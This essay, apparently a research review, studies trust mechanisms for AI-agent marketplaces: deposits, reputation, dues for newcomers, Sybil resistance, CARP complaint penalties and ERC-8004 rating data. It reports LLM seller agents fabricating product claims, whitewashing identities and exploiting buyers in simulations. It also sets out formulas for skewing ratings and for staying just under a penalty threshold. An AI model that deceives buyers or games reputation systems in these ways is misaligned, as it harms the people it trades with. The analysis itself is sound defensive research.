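Both experiments used perfect judges, which makes f zero and removes the upper limit on the deposit. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* uses a flawless "oracle" in place of the jury of users that would settle disputes in practice. Some Chinese platforms, including the food delivery service Meituan, already use such juries. *Improving the Governance of Digital Platforms with Interactive Marketplace Experiments*, a set of slides from a pilot with 50 users, lists imperfect judging and the arbitrary size of the deposit as open problems.

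One way to motivate judges is to pay them only if they all agree. *Market tallies* (2026) shows that honest reporting is then stable, because a judge that breaks the agreement loses its reward. It also shows that unanimity alone does not ensure truth, since judges who all expect the same false report have the same reason to give it. AI judges that run on the same model might agree on a false report without coordinating, because they make the same mistakes. The ERC-8004 validation registry lets outside checkers record their verdicts, but it does not establish whether those verdicts are right.

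Buyers also have reasons to lie. Suppose a buyer that wins a complaint receives the seller's deposit of 120, and judges wrongly uphold one in ten complaints against honest work. A false complaint is then worth 12 on average, so it is profitable unless the fee for complaining is higher than 12. A cheated buyer that wins nine times out of ten would still complain at any fee below 108. A fee of 20 would therefore stop false complaints while leaving cheated buyers with a strong reason to complain. More accurate judges widen the range of fees that work.

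*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) proposes a stiffer penalty. A program on a blockchain holds the deposits, and a buyer that disputes the information it bought must submit evidence. If the evidence fails or arrives late, the sellers share all the deposits, after costs. If the evidence succeeds, the buyer takes the deposits. The penalty discourages false complaints but may also deter honest buyers that are unsure of their case.

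The deterrent is also weaker when cheated buyers don't complain. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982) addresses warranties when some consumers do not seek redress. If judges catch every reported cheater but only half of victims report, p is 50%, and the deposit has to be twice as large as it would be if every victim reported. A buyer agent can file a complaint in seconds, which should help as long as it notices that something is wrong.

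### Tied-up capital and hidden results

An honest seller gets its deposit back but cannot use the money in the meantime. If each deposit is 120, a seller with twenty jobs under way needs 2,400 for deposits, three times what the jobs cost it. If borrowing costs 10% a year, each deposit costs 1 per month. An honest seller has 7.6 left from each job after false penalties, so it can wait about seven and a half months before interest uses up its profit. Large sellers that borrow at lower rates can wait longer, so deposits may protect them from small competitors.

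In TruthMarketTwin, each seller has $18 per round, and Lei and colleagues note that warrants are less beneficial if deposits have to come out of that budget. Making and backing one high-quality product would then take $12, and the remaining $6 would pay for three low-quality ones, for a total profit of $7. A seller that made nine low-quality products and described them honestly would earn $9, so the deposit would push honest sellers towards low-quality products. In the runs with warrants, sellers averaged 3.6 high-quality products per round, which left too little for even one $8 deposit, so any deposits they posted cannot have come out of the budget.

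A deposit can deter cheating even when buyers never learn whether the work was good, provided an expert checks a random sample. Suppose the expert recognises 90% of bad summaries and wrongly condemns 2% of good ones. If the expert checks one job in ten, p falls to 9% and f to 0.2%. Any deposit between 556 and 5,000 then works, and one of 600 costs an honest seller only 1.2 per job in false penalties. The earlier table shows no workable deposit at such a low p because it holds f at 2%. Rare checks are therefore enough if they are accurate, although they require larger deposits. If even experts cannot tell good work from bad, p is no higher than f, and no deposit works.

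A seller could instead guarantee a later result that anyone can observe, as Grossman proposed for quality that is hard to verify. For example, the seller of a contract summary might promise to pay if a court reads a clause differently. But a ruling may take years, and at 10% a year, tying up a deposit of 120 for two years costs the seller 24, more than twice its profit on the job.

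## Reputation and the value of future trade

A seller that expects to keep trading stands to lose future orders if buyers learn that it cheated. Unlike a deposit, those orders tie up no capital. Reputation deters cheating only when the future business is worth more than the seller would gain by cheating.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a seller makes one trade per round, and every buyer shuns it for good once a cheat comes to light. The discount factor δ is the value of a profit next round compared with the same profit now. It is lower if the seller is impatient, or if the seller may be out of business by the next round. An honest seller earns h now and expects δh/(1 − δ) from later rounds. Cheating once brings in an extra g − h and forfeits those later profits with probability p, so honesty pays if

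pδh/(1 − δ) ≥ g − h

In the running example g is 50 and h is 10, so the extra gain is 40.

| Chance that a cheat is detected | Expected future trades needed | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 40 | 0.98 |

Agents can trade many times a day, so interest between trades hardly matters and δ is mostly the chance that the seller will still be trading under the same name. δ can be close to 1 for an established service and close to 0 for a disposable agent. The condition applies only to sellers that can do the work. A seller that can only cheat has no honest profits to lose, so reputation only limits how long it can keep cheating.

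Reputation also deters cheating only on orders up to a certain size. If δ is 0.95 and cheating is always detected, the seller's future trade is worth 190. A seller that takes payment and skips the work saves the cost of the work, which is four fifths of the price. On an order of 250 it would save 200, more than its future trade is worth, so a buyer should not rely on reputation alone for an order five times the usual size.

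An agent's record may also come from work unlike the job at hand. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose keeping a separate record for each type of task and giving more weight to work that someone checked strictly. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs, 92% of them successfully according to automated tests. Another has completed far fewer jobs, but 30 of them were security audits that experts reviewed, and 85% of those audits were successful. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, their system would rank the second agent higher. It would also require collateral and check an agent's work more closely after a violation. They have not tested the design.

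### The price of a good name

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether reputation could replace courts. They assumed that buyers instantly tell each other whenever a firm cheats, and found that reputation still fails when competition pushes the price down to cost, because firms then have no future profits to lose. Firms keep their promises only if the price is far enough above cost that the profits they would lose exceed the one-time gain from cheating. They compare this price premium to "protection money".

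Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar conclusion and saw a second purpose in the higher price, which is to repay sellers for building a reputation. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), derives the exact price. If good work costs C and the worst work a seller can get away with costs C₀, the price is

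C + (C − C₀)(1 − δ)/δ

Good work costs 40 in the running example and a cheater delivers nothing, so the price is 40/δ. That is 50, the price used throughout, when δ is 0.8, and about 42 when δ is 0.95. Buyers will not pay more than 60, so reputation cannot support honest trade if δ is below two thirds.

A buyer should therefore distrust a price that is too low. If δ is 0.8 and a seller asks 43 for the job, its future profits are too small to keep it honest. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers refuse such offers, which stops rivals from undercutting honest firms. A buyer agent that picks the cheapest listing accepts these offers and lets their sellers undercut honest ones.

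Newcomers have to earn the higher price. In Shapiro's model, buyers pay a new seller only what the worst quality is worth, which in this example is nothing. The newcomer loses 40 on its first job and then makes 10 on each later one. At a δ of 0.8, those later profits have a present value of 40, just enough to offset the initial loss. If newcomers could charge the full price at once, cheaters would enter, collect one payment and leave.

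Klein and Leffler expect competing firms to spend their extra profits on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works as collateral, and so does machinery that is hard to resell. A seller agent that rents its model and computing power by the minute has little of either, so it can close down without losing much except its name.

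Minimum standards lower the price needed to keep sellers honest. If a platform could force every seller to do work costing at least 20 on each job, a cheater would save 20 instead of 40, and the necessary price would fall from 50 to 45. Shapiro points out that such standards help buyers who want high quality but hurt those who would prefer something cheaper and worse.

Slow detection raises the price needed to keep a seller honest. If cheating is detected only after n rounds, a seller can cheat in all of them, and the price has to be 40/δⁿ. Even at a δ of 0.99, that price exceeds 60 when detection takes more than 40 rounds. Reputation is therefore a poor safeguard for contract summaries whose errors surface years later.

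A higher price may not deter a seller that can expand suddenly, because it also raises the gain from each theft. Klein and Leffler considered this a minor problem. At an interest rate of 5%, some price keeps a firm honest unless cheating would increase its output by more than 20 times the honest level, and few factories could expand that much. A seller agent that plans to deliver nothing can accept every order it receives, so the limit matters much more in agent markets.

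### Sellers that are about to leave

A seller making its last sale has no future trade to lose by cheating. If buyers know which sale is the last, they will refuse to pay for good work in it. The seller then has no future trade to lose at the second-to-last sale either, so it would cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first sale. Klein and Leffler show that no price can prevent this when everyone knows the final date.

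Trade can survive if buyers know that every seller will eventually leave but don't know when. Suppose each seller cheats once, on its last trade. A buyer gains 10 from each honest trade and loses 50 when cheated, so buying is worthwhile as long as sellers make more than six trades on average. But sellers often know when they will leave, and every seller in Lei and colleagues' simulation planned to exploit the market's closing.

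Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found signs of this pattern in the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average, and those with worse reputations were more likely to leave. This fits deliberate cheating at the end, but a struggling seller might also provide worse service and then give up.

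In the same study, a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after its first negative rating. If those rates lasted ten weeks, sales would be about a quarter of what they would have been without the rating. Later negative ratings did much less damage and arrived 25% faster. One explanation is that a seller with a damaged reputation has less to protect and makes less effort, although buyers may also complain more readily about a seller that others have already criticised.

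Language models differ in how they respond to the chance of future dealings. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each round had a fixed chance of being the last. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini models became less willing to cooperate again after a defection, and at 75% they always defected. OpenAI models became more forgiving between 10% and 25%, and in one tournament they never defected first. Reputation would therefore restrain the Gemini models roughly as theory predicts, while the OpenAI models cooperated more than their incentives required.

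Hiding the end date may help sustain cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know a game would last 15 rounds cooperated 89% to 95% of the time until the end. This does not show that hiding the length caused the cooperation, because there was no comparison in which the models knew it.

### Fabricated product listings

The theory so far assumes that buyers eventually learn whether a seller cheated. On many platforms they learn only some of the time, and the platform knows even less. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) studies this problem using merchant agents that write their own product listings. The merchants could claim, for example, that a product was waterproof or organic, and the platform could not check.

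Instructions to be honest did little. Under competitive pressure, merchants told to list only genuine attributes still fabricated some in 63% to 80% of listings. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, including a strict prohibition, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. Only one helped substantially, a warning that false claims lead to complaints, a worse reputation and a penalty. It reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when merchants were told to win at all costs, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 stayed at 81% and 72%.

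These figures partly reflect contradictory instructions. Under one version of the competitive pressure, merchants were told that their only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and under another they were told to ignore generic disclaimers. A merchant that fabricated may have followed one instruction over another. The four models are also old by late 2026.

Training can have a similar effect without any such order. In an example from *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a model's original sales pitch did not mention what the product was made of. A version of the model trained to win sales wrote that the product was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

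Newer models did better in a different kind of market. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a resale market in which 100 agents bought, sold and rated each other. Five models, including GPT-5.5, took turns controlling 20 of the agents, with instructions to describe items truthfully. Of these agents' agreed sales, 15.4% went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Exaggeration was rare, and only two listings that overstated an item's condition led to a completed sale. Agents more often promised the same item to several buyers, which led to completed sales in 58 cases. This may be poor bookkeeping more than deception, but the buyer loses just as much.

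When agents were also instructed to exploit other traders, the rate rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and it reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, mostly from selling items the agents never had. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that buyers who inspected an item would reject a bad one. Agents with honest instructions would then have earned $17.65 and those with exploitative instructions $18.18, so inspection would have removed nearly all of the gain.

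Buyers cannot easily check a claim such as "organic". Yang and colleagues showed four AI buyers two listings for the same product, one of them padded with false features. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the padded listing at least 95% of the time. This choice was reasonable because they saw only attributes and prices. To choose better, they needed information about the seller.

### CARP, a penalty based on complaints

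Yang and colleagues' answer is a rule called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), which turns complaints into a rating. Complaints are an imperfect guide, because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The complaint rate in each round is

D = d(r) × H + e × (1 − H) + noise

H is the harm, which depends on how much of what the merchant added to its listing is false and on how many buyers it reaches. A misled buyer complains with probability d(r) and a satisfied one with probability e. The merchant's reputation r runs from 0 to 1. The merchant sees it as a rating of zero to five stars, and sells to fewer buyers when it is low. After each round, r becomes

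r + ρ(1 − r) − P

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The term ρ(1 − r) lets a damaged reputation recover gradually, and P is the penalty, which CARP sets at

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty. Complaints below the threshold τ bring no penalty. Without a threshold, mistaken complaints would keep an honest seller's rating permanently below five stars, and a penalty harsh enough to deter liars would make honest sellers lose many of their customers.

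The factor 1 + λr increases the penalty for sellers with better ratings. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6, so a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no stars as about a five-star seller. The table gives an example with λ at 3.6 and their threshold of 7.5%, assuming that 5% of satisfied buyers complain.

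| | No stars (r = 0) | Five stars (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a misled buyer complains | 92% | 20% |
| Complaint rate for an honest seller | 5% | 5% |
| Complaint rate if the harm H is 0.5 | 48.5% | 12.5% |
| Complaints above the threshold | 41% | 5% |
| Penalty without the factor 1 + λr | 0.41c | 0.05c |
| Penalty under CARP | 0.41c | 0.23c |

The honest seller receives no penalty at either rating. The extra severity raises the five-star liar's penalty from about an eighth of the lower-rated liar's to more than half. It is still smaller because the threshold excludes the same number of complaints for both liars, and the five-star liar has fewer to begin with.

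### How CARP performed

The simulated markets used real product catalogues, with 30 merchants competing over five or six rounds. Merchants saw only some of a product's true attributes. A claim counted as fabricated if nothing in the full record supported it, so a correct guess did not count. The penalty rule could not use the full record.

Yang and colleagues scored each rule by adding the share of buyers who were still misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost. CARP did best on this measure with all four models, and it was the only penalty under which honest sellers lost no sales.

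| Penalty rule | Honest sellers' sales retained |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Flat penalty for every complaint | 91% |
| Average that favours recent complaints | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole record | 96% |
| Alarm when complaints accumulate | 96% |
| CARP without the threshold | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

A rating penalty protects buyers by sending customers away from liars. It may also persuade liars to stop, but that depends on more than the rating. To test this second effect, Yang and colleagues compared merchants whose ratings fell when buyers complained with merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they claimed. The penalty by itself made almost no difference to how much merchants fabricated, even though they saw their ratings fall.

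Merchants changed their behaviour when the software added a short message, called SPARC, to their prompts after their ratings fell. The message said that the merchant's reputation and sales had dropped, attributed this to the merchant's latest change to its listing, and instructed it to reverse that change. Fabrication then fell, but merchants resumed it once their ratings recovered. A second version of the message stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds and instructed merchants not to reintroduce the change. With this version, the share of added claims that were false was 57 percentage points lower for Gemma and 62 points lower for Llama, the two open models, than for merchants that faced no penalty. It was 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed models. A message of similar length that only asked merchants to review their workflow had no effect.

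Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants became honest out of self-interest, since the message never mentions honesty. But the message does identify a cause and give an order, so a merchant could have stopped lying simply by following that order. The experiment did not include merchants that received the message when lying carried no penalty, which would have helped separate the two explanations. The merchants' stated reasons don't show which explanation is right either. Under the penalty, 62% to 80% of their explanations linked a fall in their own ratings or sales to a claim they had added, but the message had just suggested that link, and merchants whose ratings never fell had no such drop to explain.

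Stating the rule in advance worked less well than SPARC. When the prompt in every round included an explanation that false claims lead to complaints and fewer sales, merchants often reasoned about this correctly, but about half of their added claims were still false, compared with 6% to 31% under SPARC. For agents like these, a penalty may need to come with a clear explanation when it takes effect. A platform could send such a message to every seller, but an owner who profits from fabrication could filter it out before the agent reads it.

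### What CARP assumes

The platform can use CARP without knowing the truth about any product, but to set the threshold it has to know how often satisfied buyers complain. Yang and colleagues estimate this rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints and add a margin, which works if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. The merchants in their own study mostly fabricated when competition was intense. In such a market the estimate could be too high, and the threshold would then miss real lies. They suggest using a smaller group of the best sellers if liars are common, but the platform would first have to know that liars are common.

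The platform also cannot observe how scrutiny falls as reputation rises, because it never learns which buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues chose a curve for this relationship and used it both to set λ and to generate the simulated complaints. The results therefore show how CARP performs when its designers have guessed the curve correctly. Yang and colleagues leave estimating the curve from audits to future work.

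A careful liar could keep its complaints just below the threshold. If it knows the complaint rates, it can cause harm of

H = (τ − e)/(d − e)

without paying any penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a liar would mislead 2.3% of buyers in their standard setting and 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complained. In the table's example, where 20% complain about a five-star seller, H is one sixth. The models they tested could not find this balance. When instructed to stay just under the threshold, they fabricated 47% to 77% of their added claims, and their ratings collapsed. A more capable model may calibrate better, especially if it can test the threshold with several accounts.

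These results all come from simulation, over a few rounds, with buyers who complained at the assumed rates. The merchants could not collude, post fake complaints about rivals or escape a bad rating by taking a new identity.

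## New and fake identities

A seller that can register again under a new name can escape its bad ratings, which the merchants in Yang and colleagues' markets could not do. Suppose a seller makes one trade per round and earns 10 if it is honest or 50 if it cheats. Suppose also that buyers detect every cheat and δ is 0.9. A good name is then worth 100 to an honest seller, 10 from the current trade plus 90 from later ones. If names are permanent, a seller that cheats once gains 40 but loses the 90 from later trades. If new names are free and buyers trust newcomers, it loses nothing by cheating and can collect 50 in every round. The GPT-4o sellers in Lei and colleagues' interviews often chose this kind of whitewashing.

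### Dues for newcomers

In the late 1990s, a woman joined an online support group and invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. After the members found her out, she told new stories in other groups, and in the last one she claimed to be dying of AIDS. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses her case to introduce a model of how cooperation changes when people can easily take new names.

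In the model, a large population meets in random pairs each round and plays a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector that meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to every name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. But when players can change names at will, a defector can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to defect forever after anyone's first defection, but then a single vandal or typing error would end all cooperation.

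Friedman and Resnick's solution is to impose dues on newcomers. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is allowed to defect in return. Anyone who starts again under a new name faces the same treatment again. If one player in ten leaves each round, established players need to exploit newcomers in only about 58% of rounds to make whitewashing unprofitable. Real examples of dues include the lower prices that new sellers accepted on eBay and the requirement that newcomers trading cards for the game Magic send theirs first.

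In the running example, let D be the dues that buyers demand from each new name. A seller in good standing that cheats once and then returns to honest trade receives 50 now and 100 − D from the next round on. It does better by staying honest if

100 ≥ 50 + 0.9(100 − D)

which requires D to be at least 44. An honest newcomer can pay that and still come out 56 ahead. If buyers detect cheating only some of the time, a cheater pays dues less often, so they have to be higher.

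| Chance that a cheat is detected | Dues needed | What an honest newcomer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44 | 56 |
| 75% | 59 | 41 |
| 50% | 89 | 11 |
| 44% | 100 | 0 |

Below 44%, no honest newcomer would pay dues high enough to deter cheating. Reputation would also fail below 44% if names were permanent, so dues can at most restore the deterrent that whitewashing removes.

Dues of 44 also fail to keep out a seller that can only cheat, because it can pay 44, take 50 and repeat this under a new name. To keep it out, dues have to exceed 50, or newcomers have to pay them in a form that a cheater cannot easily supply. A newcomer that does its first job for free, as in Shapiro's model, earns 50 less than an established seller, and a cheater has no payment to steal. A cheater could pay someone else 50 to do that job, but it could then take only 50 under the name it has established.

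### What honest newcomers lose

Requiring dues means treating every newcomer as a suspect, even the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick describe a group for parents of premature babies that discovered an impostor among its roughly 400 members. The group began checking that members really were such parents, many members stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does much better in their model, provided that the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. A player that defected and changed its name looks exactly like a real newcomer, so any treatment harsh enough to deter the first also falls on the second. With dues, the average payoff per round is about

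1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If players stay for 100 rounds on average, dues waste about 0.5% of the possible gains. The loss is 5% if they stay for 10 rounds and 14% if they stay for 4, so distrust costs most in markets full of short-lived agents.

The form of the dues also affects how much value is lost. When an established player exploits a newcomer, it gains part of what the newcomer loses. When newcomers have to start with tiny transactions, nobody gains the value of the missed trade. Friedman and Resnick therefore expect slow starts to be less efficient than dues that pass from newcomers to established players. By the same reasoning, a discount on a seller's first job wastes less than a long series of trial orders, although buyers also learn from trial orders whether the seller can do the work.

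An entry fee can replace dues, and unlike a deposit it needs nobody to judge who cheated. But one fee rarely suits everyone. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, some players are so rich that paying 100 bothers them no more than paying 1 bothers a poor player. If one player in ten leaves each round, the fee has to exceed about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and re-entering, but a poor player expects to earn only 10 from the whole game. Agents also differ in how much they expect to trade. An honest seller that expects only four trades will earn 40 from them and cannot afford dues of 44.

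Friedman and Resnick also propose an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs a pseudonym without being able to read it, a technique called a blind signature. They compare it to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The signed pseudonym serves as a certificate. Members trust anyone who has one until that person misbehaves and distrust everyone else, so honest newcomers no longer start out distrusted. The intermediary knows who has a certificate but not which pseudonym belongs to whom, though it might guess from the timing.

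For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, because an owner can create agents at will. All of an owner's agents in a market would then share one reputation. The cryptography would not prevent an owner from paying other people for their certificates.

### One owner behind many names

A cheater can also pose as several parties at once, instead of changing names one after another as in whitewashing. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this practice its name. The paper considers systems that store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single stranger can destroy it. If one stranger runs all those computers, that stranger can destroy every copy. A buyer agent that sends a contract to three sellers and trusts the majority has the same problem if one party owns all three.

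Two agents can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur showed that an attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as a thousand members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create any number of identities. An agent market that admits honest sellers running on cheap servers cannot make the test hard enough to stop a cheater with a data centre from posing as many sellers.

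Members could instead vouch for newcomers, but if the support of ten members is enough, a cheater with ten accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Cheaters also benefit if members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, even the weakest computer could then present a different name to each group of ten and obtain 100 identities.

Douceur concluded that large systems need some central authority to establish which participants are distinct. This authority may be hard to notice. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses.

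### Which scores resist fake identities

A reputation score might still be useful if fake identities could not raise it. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score can meet this condition. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the raters are. An average star rating is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them.

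Symmetric scores are vulnerable because a cheater can copy the whole market, creating a fake counterpart for every real agent and duplicating every rating. A symmetric score cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so the best agent's fake counterpart gets the same score as the best agent. Much less effort can be enough in practice. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, cites a stronger theorem that no symmetric ranking is safe even if the cheater can add only one fake identity.

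Scores that start from the chooser's own position can resist fake identities better. One such score, max-flow, is the largest amount of trust that can pass from the chooser to another agent along chains of trust. Suppose a buyer trusts agent X with up to 30, and X trusts a cheater with up to 20. If the cheater creates a thousand identities that all trust each other without limit, the whole group can still receive no more than 20 from the buyer, because everything has to pass through X's trust in the cheater.

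A cheater cannot raise its own max-flow score with fake identities, but it can sometimes overtake a rival by withdrawing trust that supports part of the rival's score. PathRank, which ranks agents by the shortest chain of trust from the chooser, prevents both. Withdrawing trust does not help the cheater overtake anyone, because any agent that the chooser reaches through the cheater already ranks below it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues have since proposed requirements for stronger resistance.

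When an agent's score depends on chains of trust that start from the buyer, different buyers can get different scores for the same agent. A buyer that has never traded has no chains to follow, and an honest seller that nobody in a buyer's network knows scores no better than a fake one.

### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

The ERC-8004 registries, which hold agents' identities and ratings, opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every rating and all 173,473 registrations on the three chains up to May 13.

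| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
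| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. Even the 3% to 15% may overstate the share of working agents, because it counts the services that agents declare, whether or not those services respond. Placeholders are not necessarily fraudulent, since some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

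*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agent identities appeared within 7.7 hours and belonged to 394 wallets. Only 72 of the identities had descriptions that Liu could retrieve and read. When Liu took a snapshot of the ratings about ten weeks later, a single address had written 645 of the 980.

The contract stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but an owner can create another wallet and rate it from there. Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing where their funds came from. Every new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so they found the account that first sent currency to each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, and treated the same address on different chains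 as one source. They did not count smart contracts as sources, because a contract may fund many unrelated users.

Wallets funded from the same source may still have different owners, since a platform might fund wallets for real customers. A careful cheater could also avoid detection by funding each wallet separately. But the largest groups also behaved like automated systems, moving from agent to agent and leaving similar scores and the same labels each time. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

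Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The more common problem is that an agent has no ratings left once the flagged ones are removed.

### How one rating can change a score

Xiong and colleagues also studied how easily a cheater could manipulate the simple average that the contract calculates. Ratings can be as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. To move an agent's average from m to τ when it already has n ratings, a cheater posts one rating of

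(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Reviewers also enter large numbers honestly, because they use the same field to record response times and revenue in dollars. An average of such different quantities means little even if every reviewer is honest.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent such extreme entries, but a cheater could still post several perfect scores. It would need

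n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

of them, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten perfect scores to reach 90, at a total cost of less than three cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one. A median would be harder to manipulate than an average, because the cheater would have to post about half of the ratings.

Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings include no evidence of a deal, either as proof of payment or as a link to a task, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard require such evidence, limit the influence of each funding source, and make ratings more expensive where more money is at stake. Requiring proof of payment would achieve little by itself, because a cheater can pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the network fee.

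The standard's designers intended others to build better scores on top of the registry. The contract's averaging function therefore requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings it should count. A buyer with its own list of trusted reviewers would get a score that starts from its own position, as Cheng and Friedman's result implies it should. But the reviewer reputation systems that could supply such lists did not exist when Xiong and colleagues wrote. Some developers have built partial remedies, which help only the buyers that use them. Nuwa's version of the registry limits ratings to 0–100, and Helixa ignores the average and calculates its own score for agents on Base.

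An identity can also be transferred to a new owner, because it is a token, and its ratings go with it. Liu counted 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 identities, though some of these may have been platforms handing identities to users rather than sales.

A market in names gives a seller about to retire a reason not to cheat on its last trade, because it can sell a good name. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which this works. But the new owner may be a cheater, and buyers would then judge it by a record it didn't earn. In the running example, a good name saves its new owner 44 in dues, and a cheater could pay that much for the name and still profit from one theft. Transfers are public, so a buyer agent can at least discount ratings that an identity received before its latest change of owner.

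### The Lemon Market

The registry data do not show whether fake identities cost buyers money. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulation called the Lemon Market, where twelve AI sellers offer used cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. Depending on the run, a single deceiver controls zero, three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars are in poor condition, but it advertises them as better and gives its identities different writing styles. A car in perfect condition is worth $50,000 to a buyer, and one in poor condition is worth $5,000.

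Each buyer sees up to five listings per round, with the seller's reputation but not its name, and may buy one car. After buying, it rates how well the description matched the car. A seller's reputation is the share of positive ratings among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the deceiver's identities falls below 0.3, the deceiver replaces that identity with a new one. Every newcomer starts with a good reputation of 0.8, which is the opposite of charging dues.

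The buyers avoided most of the fakes anyway. When the deceiver had three identities, a quarter of the sellers, it received less than 5% of revenue whichever model the buyers used. When it had nine, three quarters of the sellers, it received between 10% and 17%. Buyers running on Claude Sonnet and GPT let more fraud through than those running on Gemini. Honest trade also fell, because wary buyers placed about six bids per round instead of ten.

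Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the deceiver's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues therefore gave Gemini buyers a more sceptical prompt, which listed the usual prices for each level of quality and told them to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own experience. With six fake sellers, this prompt reduced the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% and almost eliminated the buyers' previously large losses, without reducing trade much.

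Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a sceptical buyer. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, although the number of fake sellers increased from three to about seven during training. It bought from fake sellers 11% of the time. It was also wary of honest sellers, and its rate of buying from them varied between 17% and 33% during training. The deceiver did not learn in response, so the test does not show how long the buyer's advantage would last.

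Only buyers who had bought a car wrote reviews in the Lemon Market, so the deceiver could not use its fake identities to praise itself, as it could on ERC-8004. The buyers' success depended partly on ratings that a real deceiver could have bought for less than a cent. Karten and colleagues also did not vary the reputation that newcomers start with, so their results do not show how much a lower starting score would have protected buyers.

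### Limiting what a buyer can lose

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that agent markets on blockchains had more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026. It proposes a payment system that limits the total buyers can have at risk with all of a cheater's identities at once, without determining which identities are fake.

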